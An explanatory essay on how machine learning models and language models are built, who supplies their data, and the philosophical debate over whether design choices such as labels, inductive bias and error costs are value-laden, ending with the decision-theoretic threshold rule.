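# Political and ethical assumptions in machine learning systems, and the people who produce the data

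## How a machine learning model is made, and who supplies its data

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples, instead of having a person write out the rules the computer follows. To build a spam filter, for example, a person gathers emails labeled as spam or not spam and runs a program that searches for a formula to fit them. The resulting formula, called a model, can then sort emails that nobody has looked at. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large models.

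The people who build a machine learning model decide what it should predict, which examples it learns from, what counts as a right answer and how bad each kind of mistake is. Some of these decisions look purely technical and others are plainly moral or political, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can separate the two. The examples come from data producers, the people whose writing, behaviour, labels or ratings become training data. Most people who use the internet are now data producers.

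### A filter for abusive comments

Suppose a newspaper lets readers comment under its articles and receives more comments than its moderators can read. The editors could close the comments or hire more moderators, but they decide to build a filter. They must then choose whether it will predict that a comment is abusive, that it breaks the site's rules, or that other readers will report it. These predictions can differ, since a polite defence of an unpopular view may draw dozens of reports.

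Next the team needs comments to train the model on. The newspaper's archive is the obvious source, but moderators have already deleted the worst comments, so a random sample of what remains will contain very little abuse. The team might search for swear words to find more, but the collection will then have a lot of swearing and little abuse without it. Somebody has to decide how to search, how many years to go back and whether to include comments in other languages.

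Each comment then needs a label, which is the answer the model will learn to reproduce. Here the labels are "abusive" and "not abusive", and someone must write down what they mean. That person has to consider, for example, whether it is abusive to call a minister or another reader a liar, and whether a slur counts when the writer applies it to himself. The people labelling the comments will decide for themselves, comment by comment, whatever the written definition leaves open.

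The people who label the data are called annotators, and they are usually paid. The requester is the company or researcher who orders the labels, writes the instructions and accepts or rejects the work. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) summarises an established way to run such a job, which comes from the social sciences. The requester draws up a scheme of labels with definitions and examples, especially for borderline cases. Annotators practise with it and get feedback, and their difficulties may lead the requester to change the scheme. Then several annotators independently label at least some of the same items, so that the requester can measure how often they agree. Where they disagree, the requester either takes a majority vote or has them talk it through, and this choice can affect which label an item gets.

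The designer also decides what information about each comment the filter uses. It might use the words alone, or also the comment above and the writer's past record. These inputs are called features. Ciston, in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, stresses that the people who create and use a dataset select its features, which do not come ready-made with the data.

Before training, the designer needs a loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors and so defines what counts as improvement. It sets the penalties for letting abuse through and for blocking a harmless comment, and making them equal is also a choice. Training changes the model in small steps to reduce the total loss. The trained model then estimates the probability that each new comment is abusive, and someone has to set the threshold above which the filter acts.

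To test the filter, the team normally holds back part of the labelled comments and checks the model's answers against them. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not a fault that runs through the whole collection, because the test comments have the same fault. Geiger and colleagues give the example of Wu and Zhang, who reported in 2016 that their model could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. But the criminals' pictures came from prison mugshots and the others from professional networking profiles, and people seldom smile in mugshots. The critics Bergstrom and West argued that the model had learned to detect smiles. It would still have scored well on more test pictures from the same two sources.

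The newspaper makes its last set of decisions at deployment, when it puts the filter to work. It decides whether the filter will delete a comment, hide it or pass it to a moderator, whether to tell the writer, and whether to hear appeals. If it later retrains the filter on readers' reports and moderators' rulings, readers who click "report" are also producing training data.

### Two meanings of "weight"

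The word "weight" has two different meanings in discussions of machine learning, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A very simple version of the comment filter shows the difference.

The filter can keep one number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a comment and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the comment is abusive, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. The model learns the weights, which all start at zero. If the first training comment contains the word "moron" and annotators have labelled the comment abusive, the model gives 0.5 but the label is 1, so the error is 0.5. The training program multiplies that error by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result, 0.05, to the weight of every word in the comment. Over many thousands of comments, the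 weight for "moron" rises because the word keeps appearing in comments labelled abusive. The weight for "the" moves up and down about equally and stays near zero.

No one on the team chose the final number for "moron", but a designer can choose how much each kind of error counts. If the designer decides that errors on abusive comments matter five times as much as errors on harmless ones, the same step adds 0.25 instead of 0.05. That factor of five is also called a "weight", but it is a person's judgement about what matters, and it influences every learned weight in the model. The same is true of the weight a company gives to a goal, such as how far it wants a chatbot to favour brief answers over thorough ones.

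Larger models work on the same principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes current systems as networks of simple processing units arranged in layers. The learned weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and the training program adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. During training, the network also forms features that no programmer specified. In an image model, for example, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces. Unlike the number for "moron", a single weight in such a network has no meaning that a person can identify by looking at it.

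### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually build one in two long phases. Pre-training produces a base model, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

In pre-training, a program cuts a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Because the right answer is whatever the writer wrote, everyone whose text is in the collection has already labelled it, and developers can train on trillions of tokens without hiring annotators.

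Most companies don't publish the details of how they make their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and everything not in English. These filters removed about 85% of the documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

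They then trained a small classifier on examples of good and bad text and used it to grade the pages for quality. The good examples came largely from collections of explanations and of conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones from a general sample of the web. "Quality" therefore means something close to "resembles a helpful answer". That is a sensible aim for people building an assistant, but a historian or a poet would have defined quality differently.

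The team also had to choose the proportions of the final mixture, which they did partly by calculation. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each on a set of test tasks, and calculated which mixture should score best, so the proportions depended on the choice of tasks. The resulting mixture of nearly six trillion tokens was 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% computer code, and most of the rest was mathematical. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. The team repeated much of the code, so the mixture holds about three times as many tokens of code as they had collected, but it includes only about two-thirds of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text.

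Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material for mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. All three stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips.

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which took about nine days for the first of the larger Olmo 3 models, changes this. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. The loss works much as before, but the text now demonstrates how an assistant should behave, and whoever writes or selects the demonstrations decides what good behaviour looks like.

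Preference optimisation comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. A human annotator or another model may do the marking. In preparing one version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs so that the model would learn to be concise. They finished with a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score highly. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but not in general conversation, where somebody has to decide what earns a high score.

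Some of the demonstrations for Olmo 3 were synthetic, meaning that other models generated them. Those models had learned from human text, so the demonstrations still depend indirectly on people's writing, but the writers are harder to trace.

### Who knows, and who can set terms

Designers and requesters decide what the data are for, but data producers vary widely in how much they know about it. In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) distinguish between knowing that someone is recording what you do and understanding how the record will be used. Understanding the use does not necessarily give people a say in it.

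Paid annotators know that they are producing data, though they may not know what product it will end up in. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters pay people to do small tasks, annotators can see that the requester is buying their labels. They can turn a task down, but the requester writes the definitions and sets the price. Li and colleagues note that crowdworkers sometimes go through with requests that look suspicious or invade their privacy because they need the income.

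Writers, journalists, artists and programmers know that they have published their work, but whether they know it is training data can change over time. An article or drawing posted online in 2015 became material for language and image models years later, and Li and colleagues point out that awareness can lapse each time a company finds a new use for old work. Most professional writers have probably heard by now that companies train models on web text, but few can find out whether a particular model was trained on theirs.

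Some publishers and platforms set terms by selling licences, although outsiders know little about what individual authors receive from these deals. The owner of a website can also post a file requesting that crawlers, the programs that collect pages, stay away. Ettinger and colleagues report that their crawler for academic documents obeyed such files and did not bypass paywalls. These files leave the decision to the site owner, so nobody has to ask a paper's author before collecting it from a university's server.

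When they join, Wikipedia editors choose to work unpaid and in the open, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text. Li and colleagues argue that this openness leaves editors little power to keep technology companies from profiting from their work. An editor who objects can stop editing, but would lose a community, and the existing articles would stay on the site.

Ordinary users tend to know least about the data they supply. A person who skips the first two search results and clicks on the third gives the search engine information about its ranking, usually without thinking about it. Many people have labelled images by solving reCAPTCHA puzzles, which websites use to check that visitors are human. Conversations with chatbots reveal far more. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta,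 Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Most left it to users to opt out, and some offered no way to do so. This information was spread across several linked documents, and hardly anyone searches through them.

### How much of this gets written down

Judging a model's labels requires knowing at least who made them and under what instructions. Geiger and colleagues checked how often researchers report this in a random sample of 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning in fields from medicine to the humanities. They found 45 papers that had apparently created new human labels. Of these, 19 did not report who the labellers were, 31 reported nothing about their pay, and 38 reported nothing about their training. Only 21 described instructions with definitions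 or examples, and 5 linked to the labelled data.

Forty-five papers is a small sample, and omitting a detail from a paper does not prove that the work was careless. The survey team also found labelling difficult. When its labellers read the papers for plain facts such as these, they all gave the same answer only 48% of the time on average before discussion, mostly because someone had missed a detail in a long text.

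The survey describes academic practice before the arrival of chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and covers companies that build large models. It scored 13 developers on what they make public. On average, the companies met 31% of the criteria on how they acquire their data, including who the paid workers are and what instructions they get. They met 15% of the criteria on the data's size, languages and subject matter, and on whether outsiders can examine or reconstruct it, and eight met none of these. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to disclose little. IBM nonetheless met every criterion in both groups.

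## What it means for a model to contain values, and whether it must

Someone who says that the newspaper's comment filter "has values" might mean that the editors built it because they care about civil debate, that it silences some groups of readers more than others, or that nobody could defend its threshold without a moral argument. Some of these claims are much easier to establish than others. Philosophers of science have disputed similar claims about research since the 1940s, and several have recently extended the dispute to machine learning.

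### Senses of "value-laden"

In *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021), the philosopher Zina Ward distinguished four ways values can bear on a choice, and illustrated them in a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* Ward writes about scientists, but the distinctions apply equally well to software designers.

Values can motivate a choice. Ward's example is a biologist who specialises in chestnut blight because the fungus ruined her home town. Similarly, an editor might make the filter strict because she hates to see her reporters insulted.

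Values can also justify a choice without having motivated it. Ward imagines Peter, who stops eating meat to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Animal suffering is a good reason for his decision, but it didn't motivate him. Similarly, suppose an engineer working on a newspaper's comment filter copies a threshold of 0.5 from a tutorial without thinking about it. The engineer had no moral motive, but if a reader complains, the newspaper will have to justify treating a wrongly hidden comment as about as bad as an insult left up.

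Values sometimes cause a choice indirectly. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, worried that medical research had neglected females, adopted a policy encouraging researchers to collect and report data by sex. The policy has since influenced many studies, including some by researchers who never thought about equality.

A choice can also affect something people value, whatever the reasons for it. Ward gives the hypothetical example of a city that builds pickleball courts in a park and unintentionally damages the community, because residents start quarrelling over line calls and court time.

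People also say that a chatbot has values when its answers express opinions, for example about taxes. Ward's scheme doesn't cover this sense, because it concerns people's choices rather than a program's output. A credit-scoring model can be value-laden in all four of Ward's senses without ever expressing an opinion. When a chatbot does express opinions, they may be ones that none of its designers wanted.

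Two of the four senses apply to nearly everything. Someone at the newspaper decided that abusive comments were worth spending money on, and all the engineers' later decisions followed from that one, so values helped cause every part of the filter. The filter also determines what readers see, so it is bound to affect something they care about. The newspaper's spreadsheets are value-laden in the same two senses. A person could accept all of this and still believe that the engineers' own work was purely technical.

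Finding out which values a particular choice promotes takes more work, and Ward notes that the answer can be surprising. In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo argue that scientific concepts and methods can promote some values at the expense of others, whatever the motives behind them. One of their examples is mainstream economics' long refusal to count housewives' work as labour.

A design choice is value-laden in a sense worth arguing about if moral, social or political considerations helped motivate the designers to make it, or if they are needed to justify it. Motives vary from one team to the next, so they cannot support a claim that every model *must* contain values. That claim makes most sense as one about justification, which is also how Ward reads the best-known argument for values in science.

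One reply to any such claim is that when the evidence leaves two options open, the designers could toss a coin, so that no moral or political value decides between them. Ward thinks this works against a claim about the designers' motives, but an option has the same effects on other people however it was chosen. A coin toss also avoids moral justification only by giving no justification at all. Engineers do leave some things to chance, since they usually start training from random weights, but few readers would be satisfied if a newspaper tossed a coin to decide whether to hide slurs.

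### Bridges, tomatoes and airline bookings

Scholars of technology had asked a similar question about machines and buildings decades earlier. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways in which a technology can be political. First, its design can settle a dispute or give one group an advantage over another, when people could have chosen a different design. Second, a technology can require a particular political arrangement, or fit one much better than the alternatives, however people design the details. Winner's clearest example of the second kind is the atomic bomb, which he thought a society had to keep under a strict chain of command.

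Winner's most famous example of a political design is the low bridges that the New York official Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. According to Caro, who heard it from one of Moses's aides, Moses made the bridges too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers, who rarely had cars, could not easily reach the public beach he had created at Jones Beach.

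The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this in 1999. He pointed out that the rules already banned buses from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. Low bridges were common on roads of this type, and buses could reach the beach by other routes. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found that they were lower on average than those on comparable roads nearby. That fits Caro's story, but it can't prove what Moses was thinking.

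Much of this argument is about motive, but Winner's case did not depend on it. He also described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It was too expensive for small farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. Winner objected that the research had favoured large farms all along and that nobody had treated this as a political question, though he did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers.

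A machine learning model usually resembles the bridges and the harvester more than the bomb, because its designers could have chosen other labels, data or penalties. Training a large language model takes a lot of text and computing power, but it doesn't strictly require a big company, since a non-profit trained Olmo 3 on about a thousand chips. This weakens the argument that large language models are political in the stronger way, like the bomb, because only large organisations can train them.

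In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they traced such bias to three sources. The first, pre-existing bias, comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system. If a newspaper's moderators have always treated a regional dialect as rude, a filter trained on their decisions will probably do so too.

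Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is the software that travel agents used to book flights. The screen could show only a few flights at a time, and agents tended to book from the first screen, so airlines whose flights appeared on later screens lost business.

Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often because the world has changed since it was designed. For example, a comment filter may work well until a group of readers reclaims an old insult as a friendly greeting. The filter then keeps hiding their conversations.

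This classification groups cases differently from Ward's. A filter that is strict about death threats is value-laden, because its designers had a moral reason for being strict, but few people would call it biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. Emergent bias, in contrast, can develop without anyone choosing it.

### The value-free ideal

Almost everyone agrees that values help decide which problems researchers work on and what people do with the results. The dispute is about the step in between, where someone draws a conclusion from evidence. According to the value-free ideal, only considerations that favour truth, which philosophers call epistemic values, should count at that step, and moral, social and political values should not. The usual list of epistemic values comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity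 and fruitfulness (a theory's power to lead to new findings).

In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that the ideal of value-free science is untenable, although defences of it still appear regularly.

One view is that engineers could, in principle, choose a learning method entirely for its ability to find real patterns. This is more plausible than the slogan that algorithms are "just maths". A defender can still admit that the training data reflect an unjust society and that the company wants to make money.

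### Johnson's argument

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) that algorithms cannot be value-free. She cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of prejudice and commercial pressure, could build such a program. She leaves aside algorithms that run on invented data and affect nobody.

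Her argument starts from the fact that any set of data fits more than one general rule. Suppose the comment filter detects only whether a comment contains a swear word and whether it names another reader. Annotators have labelled comments with both features abusive and comments with neither harmless, but they haven't labelled any with just one. The filter must now classify a comment that swears about the weather, or one that insults a named reader without swearing. The labelled examples fit the rule that a comment is abusive if it swears, if it names someone, if it does either, or only if it does both. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

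More data would settle this small case but not the general problem, because real comments differ in so many ways that most new ones won't match any in the collection. Johnson therefore argues that a learner needs assumptions that don't come from the data, which she calls canons of inference. In machine learning, they make up an algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The assumption that the future will resemble the past is too vague to be enough, because a new comment always resembles the old ones in some ways and differs in others.

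The designer therefore has to choose among possible assumptions, and under the value-free ideal should do so using Kuhn's list. Johnson replies that nobody can cleanly separate the epistemic values on that list from social and political ones. She gives two versions of this argument, both based on the work of the feminist philosopher Helen Longino.

The justification version concerns the reasons for preferring one standard to another. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino described a rival standard, novelty, which favours theories that depart from accepted ones. She gave a political reason for it, which was that many accepted theories had helped to hide women's situation. In a field with such theories, insisting on consistency helps to keep that situation hidden. Johnson argues that if political considerations decide which standard to use, calling the chosen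 standard "epistemic" does not make the decision value-free.

She expects the same thing to happen to engineers. An engineer might choose a model with a small, fixed number of adjustable weights because it is simple, or a more flexible one because it can capture differences between groups of people. An engineer who is asked why simplicity matters more in this case will eventually have to talk about what the program is for and who will use it. An engineer who refuses has only assumed that it matters more.

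The constitutive version is about what a standard amounts to in a particular society. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not take into account that women, on average, process the drug differently from men, so the recommended dose was the same for both. About twenty years later, research on driving found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their system the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson argues that the researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of patient. Because their society treated men as the standard case, that patient was male, and the preference for simplicity incorporated the social hierarchy without anyone having to intend it.

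A defender of the ideal can answer that the researchers just made a factual mistake, and that better science would have caught it. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the mistake looked like a harmless simplification for two decades. The case is good evidence that an apparently neutral preference can contain an unnoticed social assumption. It is much weaker evidence that every such preference contains one, which Johnson needs to show to reach a conclusion about every algorithm.

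Johnson concludes that algorithms used on real people cannot be value-free, even in principle. Since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, it follows that engineers have no duty to make them value-free, and that moral debate about their design is appropriate. She supports her conclusion with a separate argument from inductive risk, the chance of a harmful mistake, which she applies to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

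### No free lunch

Arguments like Johnson's draw on cases from medicine and criminal justice, so a critic may suspect that the politics comes from the choice of cases. Dotan wanted an argument that would hold for any subject, so *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020) begins with the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning.

The filter with two features is enough to show how the theorem works. The annotators have not yet labelled comments with swearing but no name, or comments with a name but no swearing. They could label these two kinds in four ways, one for each of the four rules. The table shows how many of the two a filter would get right in each case.

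| Rule the filter uses | If swearing decides | If naming decides | If either is enough | If it takes both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing decides | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naming decides | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| It takes both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every rule gets one out of two right on average, the same as tossing a coin. The version of the theorem that Dotan uses generalises this. Every learning method has the same expected accuracy on cases outside its training data, averaged over all the ways those cases could turn out, with each way counting equally. A method that predicts the opposite of the pattern in its training data does as well on this average as a sensible one.

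Dotan concludes that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another unless we assume something about the problem. She then considers the other epistemic values, such as simplicity. The usual reason for trusting a simple hypothesis is that simple hypotheses tend to be accurate, but this reason relies on accuracy, which cannot settle the choice without such an assumption. She proposes moral and other non-epistemic values as the natural way to choose between hypotheses.

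The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (revised December 2025), objects that "with each way counting equally" is a very strong assumption about the world, because it amounts to supposing that labels are random and there is nothing to learn. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his theorems depend on that one assumption. He says that for any two methods there are, loosely speaking, as many sets of starting assumptions that favour the first as favour the second. But this comparison also counts every set of assumptions equally, and a newspaper editor has no reason to do that, because most of those sets describe worlds quite unlike ours.

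Sterkenburg doesn't think the objection destroys Dotan's argument, because she needs only a weaker version of the theorem. For every learning method there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly, and proving this doesn't require treating all situations as equally likely. So every method depends on assumptions. Dotan believes the theorem poses a new problem, distinct from the old philosophical puzzle of how past experience can support predictions. Sterkenburg sees it as a more exact statement of underdetermination, and he seems to be right, since the table contains only what the four competing rules already implied.

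### Sterkenburg's reply

In the first version of his paper, from December 2024, Sterkenburg concluded that a general argument from underdetermination does not show that learning algorithms are value-laden. In the December 2025 version, he still found the general arguments too quick but now accepted that values inevitably enter in practice. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in April 2026 with the same abstract as the December 2025 version.

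Sterkenburg wants to bring out the epistemic reasons that go into machine learning, so he concentrates on the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns examples into a model. He is not defending the value-free ideal, and he agrees that the choice of problem, the collection of data and the use of the result are all value-laden, but he sets them aside. He then divides the algorithm into a general learning rule, which is the same for every subject, and the assumptions it needs about the particular subject.

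One such rule is empirical risk minimisation. The designer supplies a list of candidate models, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. This rule has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the list has *k* candidates and the *n* training examples are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen candidate is within 2√(ln(2*k*/δ)/(2*n*)) of the lowest error rate on the list.

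With two yes-or-no features, there are sixteen possible rules for labelling comments. Given 10,000 labelled comments and δ = 0.05, the formula yields 0.036, so there is at least a 95% chance that the filter's error rate is within 3.6 percentage points of the best possible rule's. With twenty features, there are about a million kinds of comment and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The formula then yields about 12, or 1,200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. If the designer cuts the list to a million candidate rules, the bound falls to about 6 points, but someone has to choose those candidates, and if they are all bad, the best of them will be bad too.

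This is the same underdetermination in quantitative form, and it suggests why engineers like simple models. Sterkenburg has argued elsewhere that the mathematics gives a qualified reason to prefer a small or simple class of candidates, but no reason to think that a simple model is more likely to be true.

Bayes's rule is the other general rule he discusses. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose only two rules for abuse are possible, and annotators follow the correct one 90% of the time. A comment names a reader but doesn't swear, and they label it abusive. Someone who gave the naming rule a probability of 0.5 should raise that to 0.9, and someone who started at 0.2 should raise it to about 0.69. Philosophers have argued in several ways that rational people must reason like this. According to one argument, anyone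 whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Sterkenburg first objects that Johnson's argument needs a social setting in which someone chooses a standard, as the Ambien researchers did. General rules come from theorists trying to work out what good reasoning is, and a designer in any society can rely on their proofs. He admits that the proofs have weak spots. The argument from bets seems to be about money more than truth. The assumption that examples are a random sample is often false. Theorists adopt it partly because it makes the mathematics easier, which is very different from adopting it for political reasons.

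He argues, however, that designers can adopt assumptions about a particular subject because they believe them. His example, adapted from the philosopher John Norton, is a chemist who finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and infers that all samples do. The inference goes beyond the evidence, but the chemist has good grounds for thinking that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Similarly, a designer who knows that people often swear at the weather has a factual reason to reject the rule that swearing always makes a comment abusive. This also answers Dotan, who moves from accuracy to general virtues such as simplicity without considering such local knowledge.

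A sceptic can keep asking what justifies the local knowledge until there are no answers left. David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century. Johnson and Dotan both appeal to his puzzle, though Dotan treats her own challenge as a different one. Sterkenburg replies that moral values would not help, and that lacking an epistemic justification does not by itself bring in a moral one. If the sceptic is right, nothing justifies the assumption, and if a moral value could, philosophers would have solved Hume's problem long ago.

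Johnson answers in a footnote that justification has to stop somewhere, and that deciding to stop at one point and get on with the work is a practical decision, which depends on values. Sterkenburg calls this a natural suggestion but doubts that designers must make any such decision.

The two seem to want different things from a justification. Sterkenburg's reply is hard to resist if a justification has to give grounds for believing a prediction, because wanting a fairer world is not evidence about the next comment. But if it has to give reasons for building a system this way and using it on people, values belong in it from the start, and no theorem will make them unnecessary.

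### Reading zip codes in Buffalo

Sterkenburg tests his account on a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It was one of the first neural networks of its type, and few applications of machine learning look less political.

The training examples were digits from zip codes on letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, with a label from 0 to 9. The team trained the network on 7,291 of them, and it misread about 5% of the roughly 2,000 digits they had held back.

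LeCun's team wanted to limit the number of weights the network had to learn because, as the formula above shows, a smaller class of candidates needs fewer examples. To do this, they used what they knew about shapes. A digit consists of small local features, such as line ends and corners, and a detector that is useful in one part of the image will probably be useful in others. So each detector in the first layer covered a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the network applied the same 25 weights all over the image. If each of the 768 units in that layer had had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would have needed 196,608 weights. With shared detectors it needed 1,068, including one extra adjustable number for each unit.

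This is the sort of assumption Sterkenburg has in mind. It goes beyond the data and rules out an enormous number of models. It is based on a true belief about images, which it would be odd to call political.

But the team also had to make decisions that neither the facts about digits nor the theory of learning settled. Ideally, training would minimise the number of digits the network misreads. Training works by tiny adjustments to the weights, though, and these usually leave that number unchanged, so it can't be used to judge whether an adjustment helped. The team instead minimised the average squared difference between the actual and desired values of the network's ten outputs, one for each digit. This was a convenient substitute, and other formulas would have served. The team also had to choose the range of the random starting weights and the function that each unit applies to its input.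 Sterkenburg calls decisions like these epistemically unforced, and says that practical convenience drove many of them.

Even a plain count of mistakes involves a decision to weight them all equally. When a system reads US zip codes, a mistake in the first digit counts the same as any other, although that digit stands for a whole region and misreading it could send a letter across the country.

Values are easy to find outside the learning algorithm. People started the project because automatic reading would be useful to postal services, and a working system could replace the workers who read zip codes by hand. Somebody judged that handwriting from Buffalo was representative enough. LeCun's team blamed some errors on "writing styles not present in the training set". Many Europeans cross their sevens, for example, and a post office that handled a lot of their mail might have wanted different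 training data.

### What survives on each side

All three philosophers agree that no algorithm learns from data alone, and Sterkenburg grants that every system in use is value-laden somewhere. Johnson's examples also show that words like "simple" and "accurate" deserve suspicion when the data are about people. But it does not follow that moral or political values must settle whatever the data leave open. The network that read Buffalo's zip codes, for example, generalized beyond its data largely by relying on true assumptions about shapes.

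Sterkenburg, for his part, concedes that designers cannot turn a general rule into working software without non-epistemic judgements. He leaves open whether convenience and cost count as values of the kind Johnson means, and he notes that Brown finds them no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. Whether they do probably depends on the consequences of the choice. If LeCun's team had picked a different range of starting weights, nobody would have had a moral complaint. But a hospital that chooses a cheaper method knowing that it works less well for some patients has made a moral decision, even if the engineers describe it as a matter of computing time.

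He also doubts that the learning algorithm can be separated from the rest of the work. The formula for scoring errors is part of both the statement of the problem and the method of solving it, so a moral view about which errors matter can enter the algorithm through it. His clearest example is from 1989. Many current networks have far more weights than the classical theory would recommend and still do well on new cases, for reasons that theorists do not fully understand. Their inductive bias seems to come from the training procedure as well as the structure of the network. It is harder to say that such a model's assumptions express somebody's knowledge of the subject.

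None of this affects moral objections to prediction as such. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (Ratti, 2026) argues that the basic assumption that the world will not change drastically helps to erode human agency. A bank that turns down an applicant because similar people failed to repay may be making a well-founded prediction, but the applicant can still object to it.

The distinction between epistemic and other reasons is useful in ordinary disputes. If a reader complains that the comment filter treats dialect as abuse, the remedy depends on whether the designers had a false belief about how people talk or knew how people talk and didn't care. On a strict reading of Johnson's argument, where no reason is purely epistemic, it is harder to say what the difference is.

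Even if values may enter inquiry, we still need to know which uses of them are acceptable. Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, proposes that values guide inquiry illegitimately when they drive it to a conclusion fixed in advance. By this test, an editor who worries about harassment may reasonably ask the team to look for kinds of abuse that the filter misses, but she may not have the labels changed until one party's supporters come out as the worst offenders.

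Sterkenburg leaves the argument from inductive risk almost untouched, and remarks that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument that values are necessary. The argument depends only on predictions sometimes being wrong and somebody having to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, not on underdetermination leading to politics.

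## How much each error counts: objectives, thresholds and fairness measures

When a comment filter estimates a 30% chance that a comment is abusive, someone still has to decide whether 30% is enough to hide it. That depends on how bad it is to hide a harmless comment compared with publishing an abusive one. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which they first made about scientists.

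### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner set out the argument in 1953. No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be", which is an ethical question. In Johnson's version of his example, engineers should demand much better evidence that a buckle will hold if it is for a seat belt than if it is for trousers. She adds that a machine learning program for detecting human shapes can be wrong a quarter of the time if it only switches on office lights, but has to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

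Heather Douglas took up the argument in 2000 and pointed out that researchers run such risks long before they reach a conclusion, because they also accept data, methods and interpretations that may be wrong. An annotator who can't tell whether a comment is a joke or a threat, and labels it harmless, takes a small risk of this kind. Douglas also argued that scientists must consider the consequences of their mistakes, because the public treats them as authorities. Johnson thinks this argument is even stronger for software, since one program can influence far more decisions than one scientist can.

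Decision theory gives an exact answer to "how sure?" when there are two options and two ways to be wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients should have a further scan for cancer. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer, c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the hospital scans the patient, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. If it doesn't scan, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Scanning is at least as good when

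(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN,

and rearranging this gives the threshold rule:

scan when *p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

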